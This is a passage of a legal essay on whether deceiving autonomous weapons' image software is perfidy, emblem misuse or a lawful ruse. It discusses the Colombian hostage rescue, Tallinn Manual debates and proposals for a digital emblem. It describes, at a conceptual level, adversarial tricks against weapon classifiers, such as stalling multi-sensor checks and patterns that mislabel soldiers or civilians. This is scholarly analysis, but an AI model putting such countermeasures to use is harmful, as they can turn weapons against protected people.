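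Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can force a defence of this kind to raise the alarm every time. Using several sensors gives the attacker more opportunities, because disturbing any one of them is enough to create a disagreement. In the example of three independent sensors, each fooled one time in ten, the attacker fools all three only one time in a thousand but fools at least one 27 per cent of the time. A system that attacks only when all three agree is therefore very hard to trick into striking an ambulance but fairly easy to stall. Fighters who cause a disagreement may gain enough time to move away or to fire first.

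How much the delay matters depends on the situation. A drone that can circle for an hour can look again from another angle. Zhou and colleagues suggest taking several pictures in quick succession to deal with unnecessary warnings. A missile in its last seconds can only continue or turn away. Asking a person fails if the enemy jams the data link, and helps little if that person tends to accept the machine's label, as Patriot crews did. Armies could limit how long a weapon waits for an answer, but a weapon that then attacks by default will attack in the cases nobody has resolved.

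## When deceiving a machine is perfidy, emblem misuse or a lawful ruse

Fighters who stall or mislead a weapon's software do not necessarily break the law of war, which allows most deception and forbids mainly the kinds that exploit protected status. States wrote the rules before weapons could interpret images, and lawyers disagree about how they apply when only a machine is deceived.

### Two prohibitions and two crimes

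Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting an adversary to trust that the law of war entitles him to protection, or obliges him to grant it, with the intent to betray that trust. A soldier commits perfidy if he waves a white flag and then shoots the enemy who comes to accept his surrender. The same article permits ruses, which mislead an adversary without breaking any rule or inviting trust in legal protection. The article lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples.

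Article 38 forbids improper use of the protective emblems and other signs and signals that the treaties provide for. The ban applies even if nobody is harmed. In *Perfidy in Cyberspace*, Price (2020), a US Marine Corps lawyer, gives the example of a commander who sends out a party under a flag of truce only to gain time. The commander misuses the flag but does not violate Article 37, because nobody is killed, injured or captured. Article 18 of the ICRC's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* extends the rules on emblem misuse to distinctive signals such as the blue light of a medical aircraft.

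The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, turns the worst violations into war crimes.

| Rule | What the person does | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Article 37 (perfidy) | Invites an adversary's trust in legal protection, intending to betray it | Death, injury or capture |
| Article 38 (improper use) | Uses an emblem, sign or signal for a purpose the treaties do not allow | None |
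| Rome Statute, treacherous killing or wounding | Invites the trust of one or more persons in legal protection, intends to betray it, and uses it to kill or injure | Death or injury |
| Rome Statute, improper use of emblems | Uses an emblem for combat in a way the law forbids, knowing that this could cause death or serious injury | Death or serious injury |

Improper use is a crime only in international conflicts, while treacherous killing is also a crime in civil wars. According to CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a legal guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, the ICRC holds that customary law forbids capture by perfidy, but the United States disagrees. The guide also notes that the perfidy rule does not cover operations that only damage property or have effects only in cyberspace.

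Deception is perfidy only if it betrays trust in protection under the law of war. A false identification friend or foe (IFF) reply signals that an aircraft is friendly, not that the law protects it. Price notes that armies may lawfully use the enemy's passwords and codes, because the enemy is expected to guard them. An aircraft that answers an enemy query with a captured key is therefore probably using a lawful ruse. But if it transmitted a radar code reserved for medical aircraft, it would be misusing a protective signal.

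### The Colombian hostage rescue

On 2 July 2008, a team led by Colombian military intelligence freed 15 hostages from the FARC, a left-wing guerrilla army. The hostages included Ingrid Betancourt, a former presidential candidate. The team arrived by helicopter, posing as an international aid group that would fly the hostages to another rebel area. One member wore a Red Cross bib.

The ICRC's *Colombia, Misuse of the Emblem* reprints the CNN story that followed two weeks later. After CNN reported on photographs and videos of the bib, President Álvaro Uribe admitted on national television that an intelligence officer had worn it. Uribe said the officer had panicked when he saw so many guerrillas as the helicopter was about to land, and had put the bib on over his jacket. But the military source who showed CNN the photographs said they were taken moments before take-off. In one, about 15 members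 of the team pose beside the helicopter, and the officer is already wearing the bib. If the source was right, the officer's story was false and his colleagues had seen the emblem before they left.

Uribe took political responsibility, apologised to the ICRC and indicated that the officer would face no official sanction. The ICRC's Bogotá office pointed out that the Geneva Conventions regulate the emblem and that the organisation needs the confidence of all sides to do its work. In the passages CNN quoted, the ICRC did not call the act a crime or ask for anyone's punishment.

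Mark Ellis, head of the International Bar Association, told CNN that the use of the emblem could be a war crime. CNN cited Articles 37, 38 and 85 of Additional Protocol I, but that protocol governs international conflicts, and Colombia's was internal. The clearest rule is Article 12 of Additional Protocol II, which covers internal conflicts. It forbids improper use of the emblem, so wearing the bib violated it whether or not any guerrilla noticed.

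Perfidy is harder to establish. The fake aid mission did invite the guerrillas' trust, even without the bib, but the team killed nobody and captured two guerrillas on board, so whether it violated the ban on perfidy depends on the disputed rule about capture. The ICRC's *Study on the Use of the Emblems* (2011) treats perfidious use of the emblem as a war crime only when it is wilful and causes death or serious injury, so by that standard Ellis claimed too much.

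### Whether anyone can betray a machine

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but unofficial study of international law in cyberspace, considers an attack in which malware poses as legitimate data and makes an enemy's pacemaker malfunction. Most of its experts thought this would be perfidy, even though only the device was deceived. The others disagreed, arguing that "confidence presupposes human involvement".

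Price sides with the minority because Article 37 refers to leading an adversary "to believe" something, and computers process information without believing anything. The International Criminal Court's definition of the crime also refers to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". Price also argues that the rule exists so that enemies can trust an offer of surrender and spare civilians without fear of a trap, whereas armies should be responsible for making sure they can trust their own computers.

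Price concedes that this leads to an odd result. The attacker commits perfidy if the victim has to accept the false update on a phone, but not if the pacemaker installs it automatically, even though the victim dies in both cases. Price accepts the difference because the offence lies in betraying a person, and in his example the victim was a lawful target anyway.

The pacemaker example, however, is a poor guide to weapons that look for emblems. Price argues that the pacemaker's software accepts an update because the update meets certain technical conditions, not because the sender has protected status. But a weapon that spares people marked with a red cross does so because its commanders chose to obey the law. They trusted the emblem when they configured the weapon, and a fighter who triggers that safeguard to attack exploits their trust.

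The Tallinn experts' reasoning allows this view, because they agreed that the person deceived need not be the person killed. In their example, a false email offering surrender deceives a headquarters, which then sends a unit into an ambush. The argument is weaker in a criminal trial, where prosecutors would have to identify people who came to believe something false about the target.

### A forged digital emblem on a military server

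Suppose an army puts a forged digital emblem on its supply server, and an enemy cyber unit leaves the server alone. The army has not violated the rule against perfidy, because the deception has not killed, injured or captured anyone. If the army later uses the server to help direct a deadly strike, a prosecutor would still have to show that the emblem was the proximate cause of the deaths, which would be difficult because the strike did not depend on the victims' trust.

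Article 38 fits better, but it covers only emblems, signs and signals that the treaties provide for, and no treaty yet provides for a digital emblem. The Tallinn experts disagreed about a similar case, the use of a false icrc.org email address without a red cross. To cover such cases, Price would extend the ban to any "apparently authoritative" indication of protected status.

Once states recognise the digital emblem, forging one would violate the ban even if no enemy ever checked it. The forger could not defend this by comparing the emblem to a stolen password. Price explains that the law treats passwords and flags differently because an army can hide its passwords and change them often, whereas a flag has to be visible to work. A digital emblem's signing key is secret, but every enemy must be able to read the emblem itself, so the reasoning about flags applies to it.

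### A red cross that only software sees

Jonathan Kwik, an international law researcher at the Asser Institute, gives a fictional example in *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Lieber Institute, 2024). Soldiers put on patterned sunglasses that make an autonomous tank classify them as ICRC staff, then walk up to the tank and destroy or capture it. No public test shows that such a pattern would work on a real weapon.

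Kwik leaves open whether this is perfidy. He asks whether the answer would change if the software fed an intelligence network and a commander relied on its output. It probably would, because a person would then wrongly believe that the law protects the soldiers. Even on Price's view, the soldiers would have invited human trust, and would violate Article 37 if they used that trust to kill someone.

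Kwik also points out that the soldiers cannot see the label. They may know only that the tank ignores people who wear the sunglasses, not that it classifies them as ICRC personnel. A prosecutor would then struggle to prove that they meant to exploit legal protection. Notes from the team that designed the pattern could settle the question, if investigators obtained them.

The ban on imitating the emblem does not clearly apply either. The ICRC's emblem study bases its test on whether a mark could cause confusion "in the public mind", and a pattern that no person sees as a cross would not cause that confusion. The study adds that authorities should interpret the test in the emblem's favour, but that advice was written with lookalike logos in mind.

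Price discusses nearly the same case and proposes extending the ban on improper use to images meant to look like an emblem to a machine. He acknowledges that if such tricks remain lawful, armies might give up weapons that spare protected people, or program them to be less careful. His proposal is the best available answer because a court could apply it without deciding whether a machine can trust anyone, though the court would still have to establish what the image's designers intended.

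### A soldier whom software cannot recognise

Kwik also describes uniform patches that make soldiers invisible to an autonomous tank. These are a new form of camouflage, and lawful as such, because they prevent the software from detecting the soldiers without signalling that the soldiers are legally protected.

The case changes if the software labels a soldier as a civilian, because Article 37 lists feigning civilian status as an example of perfidy. Price explains that a soldier may blend into a man-made background but may not hide in a crowd by posing as a civilian. Software can blur this distinction if it sorts everyone it detects into soldiers and civilians. A pattern that hides the signs of a soldier will then produce the label "civilian", even if the wearer only wanted to go unnoticed.

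Camouflage that makes an enemy's machine label soldiers as civilians should not always count as perfidy, because its legality would otherwise depend on which labels the enemy's programmers had chosen. A better test is whether the soldiers intended to be labelled as civilians. That requires evidence of intent, and outside observers can rarely tell why the enemy's weapon did not fire.

### Patterns that turn weapons on civilians

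Kwik's main legal proposal concerns a different trick, making civilians appear armed to a machine. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled as a rifle. In Kwik's scenario, one army hands out such turtles at a village market, and the other army's automated sentry guns shoot dozens of villagers carrying them home.

Handing out the turtles is neither perfidy nor emblem misuse. Kwik worries that each army could plausibly deny that it had enough control over the guns to be responsible, so he sorts countermeasures into five strategies according to what their users knew and intended. Because the first army wanted the villagers to die, he classifies its act as an attack on civilians, carried out through the enemy's guns. Article 51 forbids such attacks.

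This is persuasive when the harm is deliberate. Kwik admits that his scheme works poorly when neither side can foresee the result, for example when false messages disrupt a swarm of drones. The scheme also should not excuse the army that owns the guns, because that army still has a duty to verify its targets.

### Detection, attribution and punishment

*The emblem that cried wolf*, a 2010 article introducing the ICRC's emblem study, takes its title from the fable of the shepherd boy whose false alarms teach the villagers to ignore him. The study covers misuse ranging from a doctor who wears a red cross armlet in good faith without being entitled to it, to an ammunition dump marked with large emblems. According to the study, misuse left unpunished in peacetime leads to more misuse in war.

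Misuse of a painted emblem can be hard to confirm. The ICRC's *Protection of the red cross and red crescent emblems* reports that in 1987 the Contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, "appeared to be using" a helicopter marked with the emblem to carry military supplies. The ICRC issued a warning.

The First Geneva Convention obliges each state to prevent and punish misuse of the emblem, and the ICRC offers a model law for doing so. The ICRC cannot impose penalties itself, but it contacts the offender, explains the rules, suggests alternatives and follows up until the misuse stops.

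Courts have heard few cases. A digest by the Case Matrix Network, which collects material on international crimes, includes the trial of Heinz Hagendorf, a German accused of firing at American soldiers from a marked ambulance. It also cites a Nigerian Supreme Court ruling, reported in 1972, that rebels must not pose as civilians during military operations. In both cases the winning side judged a defeated enemy. The network found no international case law on treacherous killing in civil wars.

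To prove improper use of an emblem, a prosecutor must show that someone displayed it and had no right to do so. Signed emblems and certificate logs would help with part of this. A saved emblem is good evidence of the display, but not of who used the key or what the server was doing.

A charge of treacherous killing also requires proof that someone trusted the emblem, that the accused meant to betray that trust, and that a person died or was injured as a result. A signature proves none of this. Covert verification hinders proof less here than after an attack on a real hospital, because the side that checked the emblem is now the victim and has a strong reason to produce its records. But a court would have to consider whether the victim had altered them.

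Signatures would provide the most evidence against an authorised organisation that abuses its own key. An outsider's forgery fails the check, but the failure does not identify the forger. Better evidence does not guarantee punishment. In Colombia, an officer went unpunished even though there were photographs and a confession, and the president confirmed both the act and the officer's role.

### Two routes to legal force

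A digital emblem needs legal recognition before the rules on misuse clearly apply to it. Rodenhäuser, Gisel and colleagues suggested on the ICRC's blog in 2021 that it could become either a "distinctive emblem", like the red cross, or a "distinctive signal", like the blue light. The ICRC's 2022 report, by Rodenhäuser and colleagues, says a digital emblem could be recognized by revising Annex I to Additional Protocol I or by negotiating a new protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

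States last revised Annex I in 1993. Article 98 of the protocol sets out the procedure:

1. The ICRC consults the member states and convenes a meeting of technical experts, who propose amendments.
2. A conference of states adopts an amendment by a two-thirds majority of the member states present and voting.
3. Governments have a year to object. Unless at least a third of the member states do so, the amendment takes effect three months later.
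4. It then binds every member state that has not rejected it.

A government that does nothing is therefore bound, which makes this route relatively quick. It also suits cryptography, because states could replace outdated technical rules without negotiating a new treaty. But its reach is limited, because the United States and Israel, among others, have not joined Additional Protocol I, and the protocol does not apply to most civil wars. A digital emblem adopted as a signal might also fall outside the Rome Statute's crime of improper use, which refers to the "distinctive emblems" of the Geneva Conventions.

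A new protocol could avoid these problems. States used this method in 2005 to create the red crystal, and that protocol applies in civil wars as well as international ones. The United States and Israel joined it. A similar treaty could give the digital emblem the same status as the painted ones, but it would bind only the states that ratified it. States could also combine the two methods, with a short protocol that recognises the emblem and a technical annex that is easier to amend.

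Whichever route they choose, states would have to write the digital emblem into their own criminal law and enforce that law. Warring parties can use a digital emblem without waiting for a treaty, because the 1993 version of Annex I invites them to agree on additional signals that take advantage of new technology. Two enemies could promise each other to respect the emblem, but their agreement would not bind anyone else.
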